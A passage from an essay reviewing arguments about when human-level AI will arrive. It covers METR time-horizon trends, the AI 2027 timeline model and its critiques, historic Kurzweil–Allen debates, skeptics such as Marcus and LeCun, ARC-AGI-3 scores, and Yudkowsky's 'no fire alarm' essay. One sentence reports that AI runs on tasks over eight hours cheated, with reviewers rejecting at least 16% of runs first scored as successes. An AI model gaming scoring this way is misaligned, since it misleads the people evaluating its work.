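METR published the 89-day and 196-day rates before 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. The rows for those two rates therefore combine a corrected horizon with uncorrected rates. The four-month rate comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The corrected rate of 129 days comes from Metavert, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval puts the one-month horizon between March and September 2027.

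The dates in the table span 13 months, mostly because they are based on different sets of models. Someone who thinks AI entered a faster phase in 2024 will use only the recent models, while someone who thinks the recent pace is a temporary burst will use the whole series. The chart doesn't show why growth sped up, so it can't be used to determine which view is right.

### How well the horizon measures what it claims to

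The calculation also goes well beyond what METR's tasks could measure when it evaluated Opus 4.6. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and a working month is ten times longer.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

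Two independent analyses from late 2026 test the measurements. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in METR's human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, a shift of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 129 days per doubling. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

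In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian questioned whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

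So the recent acceleration may be partly an illusion, caused by AI systems crossing an easy stretch, but that can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, at 50 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. That is nearly four doublings in 12 months on the steeper part, though METR changed its set of tasks in between.

Long tasks also give AI more opportunities to cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes.

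Even a well-measured trend can change its slope. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes METR's 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the improvement that followed. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and rules out faster growth in training computation. To anticipate the change, a forecaster would have had to consider how AI research works, which a black-box forecast leaves out.

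### Whether a month-long task amounts to human-level AI

METR gives several reasons why a one-month horizon in 2027 would not mean that AI can do a month of anyone's job. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They also require little background knowledge, so the right comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the project. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

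A 50% success rate is also low for most jobs. Suppose an AI's horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Reaching a month at 80% would take 2.3 more doublings than reaching a month at 50%, or about ten more months at 129 days per doubling.

A horizon is a poor guide to whether AI will automate everyday work. Most emails take a person less than an hour to write, and AI passed a one-hour horizon in 2025, yet people still write emails. Anson Ho of Epoch AI attributes this to differences between domains, the need for reliability, and the difficulty of separating one task from the rest of a job.

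Readers of METR's chart also disagree about whether a one-month task horizon is the right threshold for human-level AI. One skeptic argued in an online discussion that important new ideas take at least a month to develop, and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, so the trend would reach human-level AI between the mid-2030s and 2040. Another participant replied that a doctorate consists mostly of tasks shorter than a month. A system with a one-week horizon might finish a doctorate if a supervisor gave it good weekly feedback. But the supervisor would still be supplying part of the judgement, and it is unclear whether AI can supply that too.

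According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics by training it on problems with answers that a computer can check. This kind of training is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

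In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI to argue that the gap between the tests and real work is growing. At 80% success, he writes, the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is evidence about the kind of work people want to predict. Naam's finding is compatible with rapid progress on benchmarks, because AI can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers while improving slowly at jobs with few such tasks.

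### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 scenario came with a timeline model, one version of which extended the trend in METR's data. The model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, disagreed about the time horizon an AI would need to qualify. Jurkovic thought about six weeks would be enough, while Lifland chose ten years. Those horizons differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that difference alone shifts the forecast by more than two years.

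The curve caused a bigger argument. The authors gave roughly 45% of their probability to growth that is faster than exponential, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.1, then 3.6, and so on. These intervals add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Starting from spring 2025, the horizon therefore becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. (The sum works like the one in Yudkowsky's early argument about researchers who run on ever faster computers.)

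In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. He pointed out that the date when the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks, not on how capable AI is today. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still become infinite at the same moment. The forecast also used a fixed 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty.

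titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, each grew faster than exponentially, and the fits were almost equally good. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few points, the choice between them has to come from somewhere other than the data.

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many curves fit the past, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting a bug titotal found moved the median arrival date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections, including another critic's, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

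They defended the idea that the time horizon could become infinite. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI succeed often enough at every task people can do, however long, not that it solve infinitely hard problems. METR's researchers had made the same argument. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must become infinite on some date, so the trend cannot remain purely exponential, because an exponential is finite at every date.

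They also argued that later doublings should be easier. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may take new specialist knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long project to another. They said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling, because an AI that weak would still be on the slow part of the curve.

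This last reply answers the objection about nanoseconds, and an infinite horizon is coherent under the definition of a horizon, but neither point establishes when AI will reach one. If AI can eventually do every human task, the curve must go vertical at some point, but growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is conceivable, though it expects the acceleration to show earlier. METR found that an exponential curve fit its data up to March 2025 much better than one that becomes infinite.

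The exact percentage also matters a lot. Lifland used his own coding experience to estimate how much easier each successive doubling becomes, and got about 7% for the step from hours to weeks and about 30% for the step from weeks to years. In the simple version above, changing 10% to 7% delays the infinity by 19 months. One reader set the model's December 2025 version so that doublings get no easier, and reported that its date for an automated coder moved to 2042.

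The authors say they rely more on these conceptual arguments than on the recent acceleration in METR's data. Their forecast therefore starts from METR's trend but argues from a mechanism involving long tasks. Lifland's account of the project in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), fits this reading. He says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and that they did the timeline forecasts later, mainly to explain their reasoning.

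The AI Futures Project generally argues in its defence that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers can see which assumptions produce the date. titotal complained partly that they couldn't, because the graphs looked like fits to data when the date depended mostly on a number somebody had chosen.

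### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

Erdil thinks extrapolating from trends is often the better way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to a minimal standard. He thinks extrapolation fails for tasks AI can't do at all or does very badly, and that forecasters should instead reason from how hard those tasks are.

His examples are forecasts that proved too pessimistic. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers can only do tasks for which programmers can write down rules, shortly before deep learning made that false. A 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time did not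 include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

Skeptics who extrapolate can make the same kind of mistake as proponents. Erdil makes this objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work exposed to the language models of the time and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a slightly better version of the same technology, but it leaves out everything AI might learn to do during those ten years.

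For tasks that current AI can't do, Erdil uses the human brain as a reference point, as Kurzweil and Cotra did. He counts their approach as reasoning from first principles because it uses the brain to estimate how much computing power is needed, even though it relies on a trend to predict the date. Human brains show that about 10^15 operations per second, 10^24 operations of training and one lifetime's worth of data are enough, given the right learning algorithm. For most tasks, AI companies already have the computing power and data but lack the algorithm.

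Erdil then estimates the chance of finding such an algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, a limit that comes from thermodynamics. People have used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, which leaves 15 to 19 tenfold increases before they reach that limit. Erdil treats each increase as equally likely to produce the algorithm. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of these increases and gives a chance of up to 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

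Erdil tries to put probabilities directly on the function that Yudkowsky called unknown. The method produces a number from very little evidence, but that number depends on treating the steps as equally likely. Erdil's only support for this assumption is the lack of a better way to narrow the range.

His distinction is more persuasive than his estimate, and it applies to METR's results. Coding horizons have grown at a measurable rate, so a forecaster can extend the trend and argue about the error bars. But none of the evaluations that AI designed for METR succeeded, so they provide no trend to extend. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI depends on that kind of judgement cannot use the coding trend to predict when it will arrive.

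## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Many skeptics distrust trend forecasts because they think computing power was never the main obstacle. They have a mechanism argument instead:

1. People can't build human-level AI until they understand how the mind works.
2. That understanding grows slowly.
3. So human-level AI is far off.

Critics in 2010 and 2011 mostly fought over the second premise. Since then, deep learning has done more damage to the first.

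### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They argued against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045. They allowed that one might happen eventually but, like Chalmers, thought software was the bottleneck. They claimed that writing much smarter programs "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (reprinted in the 2011 blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*).

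They expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Their main example was the brain. In an excerpt in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among neurons, so its structure gets harder to understand as we learn more. They also thought breakthroughs come irregularly. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that truly significant ones "don't arrive when predicted".

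AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides Allen and Greaves's argument by three ways of getting the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they had no measure of progress in either brain science or AI. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, it doesn't follow that human-level AI won't arrive by a particular year.

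Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from events nobody can predict individually. Each gas particle moves at random, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of technology projects. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers look for another and the overall trend continues.

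This is a reasonable defence of the trend in computing power, where many small improvements can average out. It works less well for a science that depends on a few large discoveries. It also mostly misses Allen and Greaves's main point, that the price of computation doesn't measure how well anyone understands the mind.

### The brain in a million lines of code

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He had already quarrelled about this in 2010 with the biologist PZ Myers. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press account of the calculation:

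- The human genome has three billion base pairs, which hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
- Much of this is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Myers replied that the genome contains molecular tools and conditions for using them, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact with one another and their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which by Kurzweil's arithmetic would take up about 12 bytes. Biologists couldn't work out its function from those amino acids alone. They had to change one protein at a time and measure what happened to others.

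Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was only using it to put an upper limit on how much information the brain's design could contain. The brain's structure is also highly repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times. The NESS (2010), a science blog, pointed out that both men agreed you have to examine the brain to reverse-engineer it.

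They still disagreed about the limit. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared the argument for it to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He also said that neurons of the same type differ from one another in important ways that the genome doesn't specify.

The processor comparison is only half right. Software reaches a processor from outside, much as experience reaches a brain, and Kurzweil granted in his reply to Allen that experience adds a lot of information, though he said AI systems could learn too. So his limit may hold for what a brain inherits. But his calculation gives no date for human-level AI, because a short design can still take a very long time to find, just as a safe can be hard to open even though its combination is only six digits long.

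Myers made a better objection when he asked for a baseline. Kurzweil had not said how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know, or how fast we are learning. Without those numbers, we can't predict when we will know enough, even if progress is "exponential."

### Copying a brain without explaining it

The skeptics didn't have the numbers either. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, accused Kurzweil of confusing data with insight. Linden, a neuroscientist, agreed that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but thought our understanding of it was growing only linearly. When scientists finished sequencing the human genome, nobody could look at it and see how a fertilized egg becomes a baby. The Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, had likewise produced few "Eureka!" moments. (Paul Allen paid for it.)

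On the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson accepted Linden's expertise but asked for his estimates. Whether progress is linear or exponential doesn't by itself determine how soon human-level AI will arrive. If we are 20% of the way there and progress linearly by five percentage points per decade, the rest will take 160 years. But if we were halfway there in 2011 and progressing by 20 points per decade, the rest would take 25 years, until 2036.

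Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, accepted in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011) that understanding grows linearly, but denied that we need it to build intelligence. People can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics, and he argued that they might likewise scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce it in a computer without knowing why it works. Hanson argued more precisely that copying a brain requires a good model of how each cell's outputs and internal state respond to its inputs, but not a theory of how the cells together produce perception or decisions.

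Linden was talking about explaining the brain, while Cannon was talking about reproducing what it does. Cannon's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reproducing what the brain does requires explaining it. But Linden was criticizing Kurzweil's plan to upload minds by the late 2030s, which required a thorough understanding of how neurons work. Kurzweil told Allen that he was not proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. So Cannon defended a different plan, which would probably take longer, because someone who copies a brain without knowing which details matter has to simulate far more of them.

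Allen and Greaves had also anticipated the copying argument. In their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, they pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because you also have to know how the parts work together. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that scanners would eventually record the brain's activity as well as its structure, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging. This imaging is weak support because it tracks blood flow over seconds, in regions that each contain many thousands of neurons.

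Nobody has yet copied a human brain, so this part of the dispute remains open. AI has advanced by AI Impacts' third route, building something from scratch. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil mentioned in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and that remark has held up better than his arithmetic about the genome.

### A proponent who wanted understanding first

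Some proponents also thought that AI researchers needed to understand what they were building. Yudkowsky argued this in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a 2008 essay included in his book with Hanson. He describes talking to a man who loved neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about a person's mind, so it can't be the reason a network works. He considered it bad not to know how your own AI works. The summary posted by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, states more bluntly that trying to create intelligence without understanding it is a common way to fail, and that real progress requires understanding.

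Yudkowsky was right that ignorance about intelligence doesn't help people build it, but it doesn't follow that they must understand it first. In response to the summary, one reader pointed out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform other methods.

Yudkowsky's second reason was that people who don't understand their AI can't predict that it will do anything good. The success of neural networks doesn't refute this argument, which is about whether anyone should build such a machine and could be correct even if somebody builds one next year.

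### What deep learning did to the first premise

Deep learning trains a large network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The people who train the network understand this procedure, but they usually can't explain why it gives a particular answer.

Allen and Greaves complained in 2011 that medical diagnosis programs contained an enormous amount of knowledge about the human body but couldn't deduce that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance. Language models can now make that deduction and answer a vast range of other questions, and researchers didn't have to discover how people do this before building them.

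Protein folding is a similar case. Myers listed it in 2010 as a problem that scientists would have to solve before they could begin to simulate a brain from its genes. In 2020 AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, without giving biologists a theory of how proteins fold. Myers had made the more cautious prediction that no computer would derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions by 2020, and he was right.

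These results refute the strong form of the first premise, that nobody can build software with broad abilities before understanding human cognition. Neuroscience may be as slow as Linden thought, but AI researchers didn't wait for it. Broad ability isn't the same as human-level ability, though, so a skeptic can still say that today's methods lack something important and that finding it will take a new idea.

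### The current form of the argument

Many AI researchers seem to agree. The 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

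The question was about a method, not a date, though people often cite the answers as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years if they expected a new method soon. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since a language model that learns to reason by trial and error could be considered either a scaled-up version of the old approach or a new one.

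The same ambiguity affects the argument of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, which R&D World describes, he said that scaling laws are observed regularities, like Moore's law, rather than laws of nature, and can stop holding. He thought they already had, and cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointing models. His deeper objection is that AI systems often fail when a problem is unlike anything in their training. He also thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while language models rely on one method, and he would prefer a hybrid system that combines several. His favourite AI system is the latest AlphaFold, because it does one specialized job extremely well.

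Marcus is right that a trend can stop, but later results seem to weaken his evidence that this one had. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had a time horizon about five times as long. Marcus could reply that companies made these gains with new kinds of training, not just more data and larger models. If so, he may have been right about scaling, but that gives little reason to expect a delay, because the companies found another way to improve their models.

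Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. R&D World compared his remarks with Marcus's. Both think AI excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Brockman expects AI to keep improving at the tasks it does worst until it can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus thinks the failures come from the method itself, so improving the method won't remove them.

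One of Yann LeCun's more specific reasons to doubt language models is that they produce text in small steps and can go wrong at each one. If the chance of a mistake is 1% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 steps it is below 1%. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. The second assumption is false when a model writes a program, runs it and uses the error message to fix a bug. AI now finishes tasks that take far more than 500 steps.

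LeCun's other argument compares the amount of data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes per second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text can't teach a machine what children learn by watching the world, and he wants to build systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. The comparison shows that text leaves out a lot, but not that human-level intelligence needs what is missing, because people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent with much less sensory data.

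François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, objects to how people measure progress in AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. With enough training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a particular task, so a long list of tasks that AI can do is poor evidence of intelligence. Progress should instead be measured by how well AI handles something new.

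These skeptics agree that language models are missing something, but they disagree about what it is. Marcus wants hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems, LeCun wants models of the physical world, and Chollet wants systems that learn from very few examples. Their disagreement makes it hard to say how long the missing piece would take to find, though it doesn't show that any of them is wrong about language models.

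### Whether success on known tasks shows a capacity for new ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued about whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know how people such as Demski had become confident that AGI was coming soon. Demski gave about a 50% chance that a rapidly self-improving general intelligence would exist by 2029.

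Benson-Tilsen reconstructed the reasoning as follows: AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, and although it may still do much worse at tasks that require real creativity, its success has been spreading, so current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. He asked what justifies the last step.

He himself thinks a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found only a few. He distinguishes between copying an idea and coming up with it yourself, even if others have had it before. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the idea, whereas he thinks language models start from what other people have written. So a model could pass many exams without having the more important ability to come up with ideas itself.

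Demski had started by arguing that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school student, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be a coincidence, since the models learn from data that humans produced. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

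Demski then argued that researchers keep finding ways to raise the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people write. If people rate its answers and it learns from the ratings, the limit becomes people's ability to recognize a good answer. If it practises on problems that a computer can check, it can exceed human judgement, at least on those problems. The second and third methods arrived within a few years of each other, and he saw no reason to think they would be the last.

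He agreed with much of Benson-Tilsen's criticism. When he talked to a language model about category theory, a branch of mathematics, it was as good as a textbook until he asked it to apply the theory in an unfamiliar way. Its proofs of new theorems tended to contain a basic logical error, and newer models only made the error harder to spot. (The unexpected mathematics results of 2026 have since made this a much weaker objection.) But he didn't think the weaknesses were fundamental. For example, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge had trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a person learns from, which suggests that language models don't always need so much data.

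Another participant, Mateusz, compared their exchange to a game of whack-a-mole, in which Benson-Tilsen names a weakness, Demski suggests a fix, and there is always another weakness nobody has thought of. Demski answered that AI researchers can fail as often as they like, because they can try again. He also thought that AI might not need every human ability before it could take over the research and fix its remaining weaknesses itself.

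Retrying makes eventual success more likely, but Demski's date depends on how many tries it will take, and we can't infer that number from the fact that retrying helps. Benson-Tilsen's phrase "truly creative" is also so vague that whenever AI succeeds at a task, a skeptic can decide afterwards that the task wasn't creative. Benson-Tilsen would need to say in advance what success would change his mind.

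Demski acknowledged that his own view was unsettled. After talking mostly to Benson-Tilsen, he expected superintelligence to take decades, but after talking to Kokotajlo, he expected it in less than ten years.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet tries to define novelty in advance with his tests. The first, from 2019, used puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. AI did badly at this for years, but in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

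The foundation released a much harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to work out the goal by trying actions and watching what happens, and then reach it. The score depends on how efficiently the AI does this compared with people, so trying everything at random earns very little. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at launch scored 0.5%. Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

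The foundation reports two scores for the same model, each with a different harness, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that shows a model the current state of the game, passes on its moves and handles the record of what has happened so far. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session.

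The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5 or with the models from March. The higher score is more relevant to what AI can do in practice, since customers can use the model with such features. A skeptic might object that people don't need anyone to build them a better memory before they play a game. That is a fair objection when judging the model alone, but it matters much less to whether AI can do the work.

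Either score is evidence against the view that current methods cannot cope with unfamiliar problems, and gives Demski's induction some of the support that Benson-Tilsen asked for. Chollet designed both tests to resist systems that rely on what they have already learned. AI took years to master the first and about six months to solve most of the second. The scores don't show how much of this progress came from scaling and how much from new ideas inside the companies, so the 76% in the AAAI survey could still be right about scaling alone.

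The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. A person can discover the games' rules in a short session, and every move produces immediate feedback. A scientist looking for a new theory, by contrast, may work for years without knowing whether the problem has a solution. The ideas that Benson-Tilsen says are missing are like such a theory, and no score on these games can show how close AI is to having them.

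## Putting a probability on a breakthrough nobody can schedule

Suppose human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. A skeptic may conclude that it is probably far off because nobody knows what to look for, while a proponent may conclude that it could arrive next year because one person could have the idea at any time.

Neither side can support its conclusion with the fact that nobody knows what the missing idea is, because that doesn't show whether the idea will be hard or easy to find. "It could come next year" could be said of almost any undiscovered idea, including one that will take a century. To estimate a date, each side needs further evidence, such as how long similar discoveries took or how much remains to be discovered.

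### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

Proponents often cite the history of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford reviewed 25 years of work on splitting atoms for the British Association in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's report on the speech, called hopes of getting power this way "the merest moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times. While crossing a London street, he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September, the day after the speech, though Szilard later remembered only the season. The first nuclear chain reaction happened on 2 December 1942.

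Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before physicists discovered that neutrons split uranium. At the time, he knew of no element that could sustain one, though he wrongly suspected beryllium. The historian Spencer Weart writes that the possibility seemed much closer in 1934, after Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie, working in Paris, found a way to make ordinary elements radioactive. MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes that Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction that year, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. But until the uranium discovery in late 1938, neither he nor anyone else could have said when a suitable element would be found.

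Accounts also differ on what Rutherford ruled out. In one, he said only that the means and knowledge of the time could not get useful power from atoms, while in another he doubted that anyone ever would. The narrower claim was correct, since firing particles at atoms one by one never became a source of power. An expert can be right that known methods won't work and still be wrong about how soon a new one will.

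A single case like this refutes the claim that leading scientists would know if a breakthrough were near, but it can't show how often breakthroughs surprise them. Estimating that would also require counting the dismissals that proved right and the predicted breakthroughs that never came. A skeptic could choose examples just as selectively, citing Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Yudkowsky, who once expected a singularity by 2021.

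### No fire alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the best-known essay on missed warnings, adds two cases to Rutherford's. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

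The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argues that nothing will make it socially acceptable to act on AGI in the same way, because people will be able to dispute every sign until AGI exists.

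He also explains why experts might not see a breakthrough coming. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else judges by their own knowledge. Researchers also tend to judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard the work is with current tools, and he thinks Rutherford's remark expressed the same sense of difficulty.

At one conference, most of a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

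The argument weakens the case for confident long timelines but doesn't support short ones. Suppose leading scientists dismiss a technology 90% of the time when it is ten years away and 95% of the time when it is 50 years away. Someone who thinks the two distances equally likely, and then hears a dismissal, should lower the chance of ten years from 50% to 49%. The dismissal is nearly worthless as evidence because experts respond almost the same way in both cases. Yudkowsky accepts this. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, and he doesn't claim to know when AGI will come.

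Events since 2017 support part of his argument. AI can now hold a sensible conversation, one of the things he said doubters would still be calling impossible shortly before AGI. Researchers still disagree about what such advances mean and, in the Cybernews poll, even about whether AGI has already arrived. But he also expected timelines to stay about as unclear until AGI was very near, and experts have responded to the advances more than that suggests, since the dates they gave AI Impacts became much earlier between 2016 and 2024.

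### Whether a "black swan" can have odds

You can calculate the probability of some events even when you can't predict when they will happen. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, you should expect to need 20 more on average. You get no warning, but the chance of getting a 1 within ten rolls is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The example is a good reply to people who object that a breakthrough is a "black swan", an event so unlike anything in past experience that nobody can put odds on it.

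We know how many sides a die has, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a scientific discovery, so any odds will be rough and reasonable people will give different ones. That is a good reason to state a range, but not to withhold odds altogether, because people act on odds whether they state them or not. For example, someone who refuses to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but plans a 40-year career as if it won't, is treating the chance as small.

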